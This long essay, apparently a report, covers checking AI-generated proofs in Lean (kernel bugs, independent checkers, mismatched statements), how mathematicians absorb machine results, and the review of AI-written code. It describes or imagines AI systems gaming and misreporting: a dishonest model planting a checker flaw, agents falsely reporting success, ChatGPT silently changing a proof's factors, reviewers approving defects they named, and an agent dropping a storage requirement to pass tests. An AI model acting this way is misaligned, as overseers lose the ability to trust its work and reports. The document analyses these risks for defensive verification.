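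Lean code that compiles may not prove what it appears to prove. It might add an axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, or change what a familiar word in the theorem means. The communities therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, confirmed that the exported proof established exactly that statement. Sutherland found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte, and found no differences, so nobody had tampered with the definitions the statement relies on.

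This part of the procedure was new. Eleven months earlier, Rute (2025) had described comparator in the Lean community's online chat as "at best, in beta" and did not know whether it was ready. Rute also thought that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, but Alpöge's proof had none.

To guard against kernel bugs, people ran several checkers on the proof. The official kernel accepted every module. An independent checker called nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, accepted the whole exported proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, lean4lean, at first stopped before it finished checking five modules because they exceeded its step limit, but it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no result because they didn't support one kind of definition in the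 proof. A newer version of con-leche did support it, and accepted the proof in just over three minutes on 64 threads.

### How a checker can fail

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Ramana Kumar published in July 2026 shows why one checker was not enough. The bug in the official kernel involved nested definitions, such as a tree in which every branch holds a list of smaller trees. To process these, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary definition. This step dropped any parameter that the original definition never used, so the kernel never checked it. Kumar's AI-assisted proof put an ill-formed expression in such a parameter.

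Nanoda did check that place, but week-old copies had an unrelated bug that let them accept certain expressions with the wrong type name, including the hidden one. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the match was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Extra checkers therefore add less protection if they share code or ideas.

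Three days after Kumar published the proof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that Lean should never accept. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so anyone could have used that short proof to make Lean accept any statement. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

A checker can also mislead people even when its kernel is sound. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem next to the check marks that Lean's editor uses to signal success. The security company had found a bug in a basic function for cutting up text. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version that compiled the Riemann proof, so a clean compilation and check marks would have been poor evidence by themselves. Nanoda, which worked on the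 exported data, is a separate program written in Rust and did not depend on the faulty function.

### Kernels proved consistent

AI models caused much of this trouble by becoming good at finding bugs, and people also used them to fix it. On July 30, 2026, Breitner explained to Claude an idea for a Lean checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner gave it up.

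The later checker, con-leche, avoids this overhead because its proof covers the checker once instead of every step of every run. According to de Moura, it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and needs fewer instructions than the official kernel. To guard against faults in the software that runs con-leche, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same fault, so running both checkers protects against a fault in either compiler.

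This is somewhat circular. Con-leche's consistency proof relies on the official kernel, which has a history of bugs, and Claude helped make both con-leche and the Riemann proof that con-leche checked. A dishonest Claude might have planted a fault in the checker to use later. To get away with that, it would also have had to produce a false consistency proof, which would have required another undiscovered bug in the official kernel, and it would still have had to get past nanoda. The consistency proof's reliance on set theory is less worrying. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

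Paulson thinks Lean's designers made the problem for themselves. In systems such as Isabelle, which he helped to develop, the kernel contains a few basic principles, and code outside the kernel derives complicated definitions from them, so a mistake in the derivation cannot lead to a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles nested definitions directly, and the Collatz bug was in that part of it. Paulson calls this theft instead of honest toil, a phrase from Bertrand Russell. He also objects to storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them, which he compares to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it has broken down too. He admits that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, though fewer than some other systems.

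Events since July have weakened the second objection. An OpenAI researcher found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel using an AI system specialized in security, but nanoda caught all of them. Strangers were also able to test the Riemann proof within hours, using programs they trusted, because it was stored as data. Paulson is right about the burden, though. De Moura concedes that the present method does not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines, and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion.

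The first objection still seems sound to me as a matter of design, and Lean's developers are acting on a similar view. They are simplifying the kernel's logic, and one of Breitner's tools rebuilds Lean's complicated definitions from five basic ones.

Experts disagree about how much danger remains. Two of them explain in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* that they bet $256 in September 2026 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof would pass comparator and survive 48 hours of expert attention.

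### Theorems whose statements few people have checked

A perfect kernel would not help someone who misread the statement it had checked. The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case in this respect, because its statement is one line long and rests on definitions people had already written and examined.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 was less favorable. About 45 percent of its 722 mathematics papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that for around 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in full generality. Its Lean code proves a corollary from the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive, but not the conjecture itself. OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the papers, but readers who see "checked in Lean" may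 assume that the code proves the main theorems.

Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining theorems would fail his tests, but as of mid-November, nobody had systematically run the tests on them. By then, a sign error had led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code.

The classification of finite simple groups raises a harder problem. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Under the classification theorem, each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the theorem in 2026. The final statement is short, but the file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. Buzzard counted around 5,600 lines in that library that contain the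 definitions that give the statement its meaning. They include definitions of most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib does not yet define. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these 5,600 lines carefully.

He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If someone had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof of it could exist. This reasoning works only for errors that make the statement harder to satisfy. If a faulty definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and a valid proof would still exist. An honest maker is unlikely to make many errors of exactly that kind, but a dishonest one could make them deliberately, so people who distrust the maker have to read the 5,600 lines or write their own.

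Statements may get longer as AI systems move further from mathematics that people have already formalized. In November, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof or disproof.

### A checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

People can also credit a correct check to the wrong document. In September 2026 OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the equations can "blow up", meaning roughly that a smooth flow becomes infinitely violent in a finite time.

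In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that they did not match. They begin with a much simpler example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. ChatGPT was told to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and the result compiled. Someone who saw only the successful check might conclude that the original proof was correct.

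The mismatches in the Navier-Stokes proof are more technical. At one step, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of another function than the result involves. The Lean code uses five more, so it proves a weaker result from a stronger assumption. At another step, on the fluid's pressure, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and his coauthors say such differences arise because the AI system revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel does not compare the proof with the paper. If the written argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

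Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Their complaint matters most to people who want to use the paper for something besides its main result. A mathematician who cites the four-derivative bound gets no support from Lean, because Lean checked a weaker bound. Students who read the paper to learn why the theorem holds get no support from Lean either.

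They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, a result about every possible text does not show how hard a particular text is to translate. After they pointed ChatGPT to both passages, it described the mismatch in less than four minutes. Finding every mismatch in a long paper would take much more work, and nobody could be sure that the list was complete.

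Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof that the Lean code could fail to match.

### What people had to trust

To accept the Riemann hypothesis as proved, people had to trust one line of Lean and the Mathlib definitions behind it. They also had to trust that at least one of several small checkers had worked correctly, that Lean's logic is consistent, and that their computers had not all failed in the same way. They did not have to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial interest in the result, or any of the 17 million lines of code. Any deception Claude had hidden in that code would have had to get past every checker.

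Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run his checks. Michael Rubinstein also used it when he repeated them at the University of Waterloo, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An agent could in principle have falsely reported success to protect its own proof. But Sutherland published the exported proof, a digital fingerprint of it, and the commands for checking it. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory could therefore check the proof without involving Claude at any step, by running the commands themselves and using nanoda instead of con-leche.

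A second proof posted the same day shows how much the formal format mattered. According to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that was meant to prove the same generalized hypothesis. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. A machine could check every step of Alpöge's Lean proof in minutes, even though it was vastly longer than Masullo's draft, which needed a reader who could judge each step.

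The same check works when somebody changes the proof. Volunteers tried to shorten the Riemann code by deleting parts that the final theorems did not use. Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8 percent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a complete rewrite. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and compiles in one or two hours on a machine with 24 gigabytes of memory.

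The rewrite's theorem statements were identical to the original's, so nobody had to establish whether it followed the original argument. Rubinstein ran the checks again, and six kernels accepted the new proof after five hours. People can therefore let an AI system revise a formal proof however drastically, as long as they keep control of the statement and rerun the check.

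## What people have learned from machine results in mathematics, chess and Go

Days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett). The remaining work, which mathematicians call "digestion", is to turn a correct but obscure proof into one that people can explain, teach and build on. People digested some of the machine results of 2026 within days but have hardly begun on others. Chess and Go players have had longer to learn from programs that beat them.

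### Tao's five stages

Tao describes problem solving in mathematics as a sequence of five stages. Someone generates a proof, verifies it, and writes an exposition that others can follow. In the fourth stage, publication, referees and other mathematicians accept the result and start to use it. In the last stage, canonicalization, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and put it in textbooks.

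Verification doesn't supply the later stages because a proof checker accepts every valid step in the same way, so its output doesn't distinguish the central idea from a routine rearrangement. Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that a good human proof also shows which parts are central, which are new and which are routine, so readers can judge how far the argument might generalize. A clear strategy also makes a proof more robust. One misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, but readers who know what the calculation was for can often repair it.

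A fluent AI-written exposition may not supply this either. Tao finds that current systems often explain trivial steps at length and skim over the most interesting ones. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered the papers of Jean Bourgain, a famously difficult writer, with frustrated notes, and by struggling through those papers he came to understand how Bourgain thought.

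William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians should judge their work by whether it helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, not by how many theorems it produces. Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with Thurston's shorter version: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." For most of history, theorems were a fair proxy for understanding, because people usually had to understand a hard problem before they could solve it. Tao expects the proxy to fail once AI systems can produce theorems in bulk. He cites a controlled test of four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. Seven of the problems got an acceptable solution from at least one system, typically for tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. If proofs become that cheap, they will pile up waiting for the later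 stages, which all depend on human experts' time.

### A counterexample that people explained in four days

On July 19, 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he credited to work by Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which people compute from the map's rates of change, is nonzero wherever the map is reversible nearby. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map as a whole is reversible. The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

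(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It is not reversible, because the destination doesn't tell you which of the three was the starting point. A patient person can confirm all this by hand. By July 21, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had also checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

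The calculation doesn't explain why such an unlikely-looking example works. For three polynomials of degree seven, the determinant can have more than 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel, but the polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. On the same day as the Isabelle check, Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), which explains most of this apparent coincidence.

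Tao's explanation starts with multiplication. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, because any of its three roots can belong to the linear factor. Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which pair of factors produced it. But if they know the original pair and someone changes it very slightly, the roots move only a little, so they can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor, provided that the quadratic doesn't share it. Multiplication is therefore reversible close to any such pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires. Tao then has to fit this map into ordinary three-dimensional space. He shows by calculation that one particular slice of the space of factor pairs works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

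Others were working at the same time. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, reports that Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples on July 20 and that Speyer gave a geometric account on July 23. In Speyer's account, the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Three of these tangents pass through a typical point, which again explains why three starting points share a destination. By July 30 Gao had extended the tangent idea to every dimension above two. In September van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, gave a method that needs less theory. The two-dimensional case is still open, and none of these constructions applies to it.

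AI systems also helped people digest the results. Gao credits Claude Fable 5 with assistance on the proofs and the writing, and Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) therefore calls Tao's post a report of AI-generated thoughts, and compares a mathematician in this position to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. This description goes further than Tao's disclosure supports. Tao also wrote the argument in the language of analysis, his own field, because he was less comfortable with the standard algebraic tools, and someone who was only relaying the AI's argument would have had no reason to do that.

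### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs because some distances occur in many directions. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point deep inside a grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 turns all of these into unit distances. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make it grow faster than n^(1+ε), for any fixed ε above zero.

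An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof, with their reflections on it, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their version is a few pages long and assumes graduate-level number theory. A grid point can stand for a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems, and used more complex systems as the number of points grew.

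Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people missed this because anyone who tries a single richer system and takes more and more points from it gets the same bound that Erdős got from the grid. The calculation gives no sign that the choice of system matters, so people had no obvious reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in this area and considered letting the complexity grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

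People soon improved the result. The model had used many prime numbers at once, and after reading the proof, Sawin saw that one was enough. The explicit exponent in the shortened proof exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin had raised it to 1.014114 by May 27. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and others also used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems. Using the proof's ideas to settle another problem is better evidence that people understood it than a clear summary would be.

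Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to measure how difficult a proof is. Suppose experts who don't know the proof receive hints until they can reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the reconstruction then takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

because an expert without the hints could in principle try all 2ᵏ possible hint sequences. For the unit-distance proof, Gowers thinks the hints would be fairly short: look for a counterexample, generalize the grid, and try number systems of increasing complexity while keeping the primes small. Gowers intended this as a measure of how hard proofs are to find, but it should also say something about how hard they are to learn, since an expert who needs only a few hints already knows nearly everything in the proof.

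Bloom gives only a "moderated yes" to whether the result improved anyone's understanding of geometry. It showed that deep number theory is more relevant to such questions than people had suspected, but it didn't provide the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. The ingredients were already in the literature, which may explain both why the result was easy to digest and why its lessons were modest.

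### Shortest paths, Unique Games and Riemann

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and many computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent 2. They had assumed the same about the exponent 3 in the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. Without further human input, Claude instead produced an algorithm that refuted both assumptions.

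In September 2026, Anthropic showed the algorithm to two experts in the field instead of releasing it directly. It offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude. Their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), presents the algorithm and a data-structure version that they derived themselves. An AI system checked the main theorems in Lean only after the paper was complete, so in this case people understood the result before it was formally checked.

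The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.99942. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is only about 2 percent larger than n^1.9992, so the algorithm's value lies in its ideas. Other researchers took these up at once, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month. In November, six weeks after the original paper, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM with an easier proof. Claude's algorithm relied on modifying known techniques for multiplying matrices, while the new one needs only inclusion–exclusion, which means adding overlapping groups and subtracting what has been counted twice. The whole solution takes about five pages. The paper also went beyond Claude's result by refuting a related assumption about sums of more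 than three numbers.

The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026 with a Lean version, may be harder to absorb. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving any problem in NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. If so, an expert would need long hints, and knowing the earlier literature would help less than it did with the unit-distance problem.

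The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Its written form is 60,000 pages long, so reading it at ten minutes a page would take 10,000 hours, or about five working years. Landymore quotes Alpöge as saying that he went for length because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. The later rewrite has about 76,000 lines, which would fill some 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page. That is a more manageable place to start, but it is still Lean code. Claude helped to shorten it for a computer to check, and that doesn't necessarily make it easier for people to learn from.

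### How AI proofs of Euclid differ from Euclid's

AI proofs might be hard to read just because the theorems are hard. To look for a difference in style, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, an ancient Greek textbook. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model saw only the statement and the definitions, postulates and earlier propositions it was allowed to cite.

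The researchers compared the citations with those in a standard English translation, using a measure called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = citations in both proofs ÷ citations in either proof

If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, their similarity is 0.5, because they share two of the four items cited. Two proofs of the same proposition by Claude Opus had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 for an Opus proof and Euclid's. Around 40 percent of the AI citations were to definitions, common notions and postulates, compared with 13 percent in Euclid. The researchers call this "building from the ground up". Where Euclid cites an earlier theorem, the models tend to argue again from basic principles. Their proofs were also longer, with averages ranging from 375 words for GPT-6 Astra to 702 for Claude Fable, compared with 314 in the translation of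 Euclid.

Much of the difference is in how explicit the proofs are. About 68 percent of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's logical path in finer or coarser detail, for instance by citing a postulate that Euclid leaves unstated, and the models had been told to list everything they used. About 27 percent took a different route. This share varied by model, at 7 percent for Fable and 35 percent for GPT-6 Astra. For the propositions with the longest human proofs, 69 percent of the Opus proofs took a different route. The study has only one human text for comparison, and two mathematicians working separately might agree with each other no more than either agreed with Euclid.

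Still, the tendency fits mathematicians' complaints. An expert reads a citation of a well-known theorem as a single familiar step. If the proof reproves the theorem instead, the expert has to recognize it among the details. This doesn't hinder a proof checker, and a beginner who doesn't know the theorem might even prefer the longer version.

### Grandmasters and Go professionals

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from it that strong players didn't already have. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns that went with its choice of one plan over another. They discarded patterns that also explained human games well, and those that a weaker version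 of the program couldn't learn from examples, reasoning that people probably couldn't learn those either.

Four leading grandmasters then took part in an experiment. Each tried to find AlphaZero's choice in a set of puzzle positions, studied its solutions, and then tried new puzzles built on the same ideas. Nobody explained the ideas in words. All four found AlphaZero's choice more often in the new puzzles than in the first set, though some improved much more than others.

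The experiment had four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero, not results in later games. But it shows one way to learn from a system that cannot explain its moves. The grandmasters attempted each position before they saw the answer, and learned from examples something nobody had written down, much as apprentices pick up tacit knowledge.

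Go offers a much larger sample. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Professionals also began to play more sequences that nobody had played before, and these new moves tended to be good.

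A program graded the moves, so players could have raised their scores partly by memorizing the openings it rated highly. Players also weren't randomly assigned to study with AI. Even so, such a sudden change after decades of little progress is hard to explain without the programs. From 2017, professionals could also run strong Go programs on their own computers, enter any position and see the program's response to each move they tried. A mathematician with a finished proof can't explore it this way unless the system that produced the proof can still be queried.

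### Whether an unintelligible proof is a proof

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann code lacks something essential, because a proof in the full sense has to be intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians value proofs because they let people see for themselves that a claim is true. Human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and the usual defense is that someone could in principle turn them into complete formal ones. That defense treats the formal proof as the ideal and the readable one as an approximation. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal.

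Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) draw a related distinction between a proof's formal correctness and its epistemic value, meaning how well it serves the purposes that proofs have in mathematical practice. Under this distinction, Alpöge's proof could be correct and still serve some of those purposes badly.

Others care most about whether a result is true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, accepts that nobody knows how or why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but thinks it safe to say that people now know it is. This view has some merit even on De Toffoli and Duede's own terms, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check instead of taking Alpöge's word for it. They still have to trust an instrument, as astronomers do.

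The two sides disagree more about the word "proof" than about what people can do with the result. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast method for testing whether a number is prime, which never makes a mistake if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. The Lean proof removed that condition after fifty years, and nobody had to understand the proof to benefit. The same is true of other theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis. But a mathematician who hopes to adapt the argument to a new problem has gained very little so far.

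### Requiring authors to explain

Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a similar rule for 2027. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, which the conference lists publicly under their names, and both authors and reviewers may use AI. Even with these rules, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as each of the two previous editions received.

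A video is weaker evidence than a talk with questions, because an author could read out an explanation that an AI system had written. Weinreich goes further, arguing that mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it themselves, and that no amount of reading or explaining can replace that. The evidence from 2026 partly supports this. The people who got most from the machine results did mathematics with them. Sawin improved an exponent, Gao moved to higher dimensions, and Chan and colleagues built a different algorithm. But they did so after an AI system had solved the original problem, which counts against Weinreich's conclusion that mathematicians should refuse to use AI at all.

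### What made some results learnable

Easy verification was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for people to learn from a result. People learned almost nothing from the Riemann proof, although it passed every check within a day, while Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood Claude's 3SUM algorithm before anyone had checked it in Lean. A short certificate did help with the Jacobian counterexample, because anyone could confirm it quickly and mathematicians could spend the following days on why it worked. Victor Wang, one of the nine who wrote about the unit-distance proof, thinks that checking went smoothly because the argument took only a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to put in the time if it had been longer.

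Familiar methods seem to have mattered at least as much. The unit-distance proof used known number theory in an unexpected place, and the 3SUM algorithm modified known ways of multiplying matrices. In both cases the right experts already knew most of what they needed. They also had time, partly because AI companies had sought them out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group could have found the unit-distance counterexample themselves with similar effort, but that nobody would have had a reason to bring them together without the AI result. Experts won't be able to give thousands of proofs this much attention, and a far more capable AI system may use methods that no expert has seen.

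A maker that answers questions could make up for some of this. The nearest example is Go programs that players can query. The mathematicians who studied the unit-distance proof could also see some of the model's reasoning, which showed that most of its effort had gone into looking for a counterexample. But Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI systems to convince people that they have a proof than to produce a correct one, and the same may be true of explanations. If a kernel has checked a theorem, a misleading explanation can keep people from understanding the result but doesn't make it false. People can test the explanation by using it to prove something new and having the kernel check the new proof.

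## Checking software written by AI

People who receive a program from an AI system can read the code, test it, or prove that it meets whatever specification they manage to write. Few programs have a specification as short as the one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems have made proving much easier, but they also produce far more code than people have time to read.

### Reading the code

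Programmers usually propose a change to shared software as a pull request, a set of edits that the project's maintainers can discuss and then merge into the project or reject. A careful reader can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a misunderstood request or a shortcut that will cause trouble later, but reading takes expert time. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a report by the code-sharing site GitHub that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Reading them for ten minutes each would take about 18,000 people working full time.

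The same paper cites figures from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for analyzing developers' work. Faros compared each organization's period of lowest AI use with its period of highest use, across 22,000 developers. When AI use was highest, the median time in review was 441.5 percent longer, or about 5.4 times as long, and the number of pull requests merged without any review was 31.3 percent higher. Other things may also have changed between the two periods, so AI may not explain all of these increases.

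An earlier study, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), seems to conflict with this finding. It found that the time from opening a pull request to closing it was about ten times shorter for those from OpenAI's Codex agent. Both findings could be true if overloaded reviewers approve some changes with little scrutiny and leave others waiting. The 2025 study also raises doubts about how thorough such quick reviews are. Better evidence may be hard to get, because some developers now review changes inside their conversations with an agent, which leaves no public record.

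Whether AI-written code needs more scrutiny than human code depends on what people count. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reported about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code, according to a headline among the documents collected for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). But *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic checkers on Python code and counted 429,247 defects in the human samples, more than in ChatGPT's or DeepSeek's and fewer than in Qwen's. Many of these defects are minor, such as a class with too few public methods. The difference in the types of defects is more useful. Code from some AI models had structural problems that were rare in the human code, so reviewers who have learned to spot human mistakes may miss them.

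AI systems can do some of the reading, but their success varies greatly with the type of fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports tests in which AI models reviewed a few short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known rates. In all five runs of one experiment, the AI reviewer questioned whether the data were sorted and then declared the function correct.

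A made-up example shows why such a bug is hard to spot. Suppose an interest rate is 2 percent after one year and 4 percent after three. A straight line between them gives 3 percent after two years, while assuming the rate grows by the same proportion each year gives 2.83 percent. Both calculations are ordinary, and nothing in the code shows which one the bank's contracts require. Each experiment used only five functions, so the detection rates mean little, but no reviewer, human or AI, could settle a question like this without the specification.

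AI reviewers also sometimes notice a fault and approve the code anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave three Claude models plausible but wrong patches (small changes to a program). In one setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. The study did not establish why, though Haiku may have decided that the request didn't require the behavior in question. People who read only the verdict will miss the warning in the text below it.

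Human reviewers are inconsistent too. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three established projects to review patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only about 68 percent of a sample of human patches that the projects had merged years before. They were working on old versions of the code without their usual automatic checks, which may explain some of the rejections. Still, the result suggests that a decision to merge depends a good deal on who reviews the patch.

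None of these studies involved a capable maker hiding a fault in a large program. Their detection rates are probably optimistic for that case.

### Passing the tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are easy to repeat, and a failure is easy to interpret. Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people can examine a reported bug for themselves. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because it covers only the inputs someone tried and the requirements someone remembered to test.

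People tend to forget requirements that seem too obvious to mention. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a database that passed its tests but was useless, because a coding agent had made it six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data.

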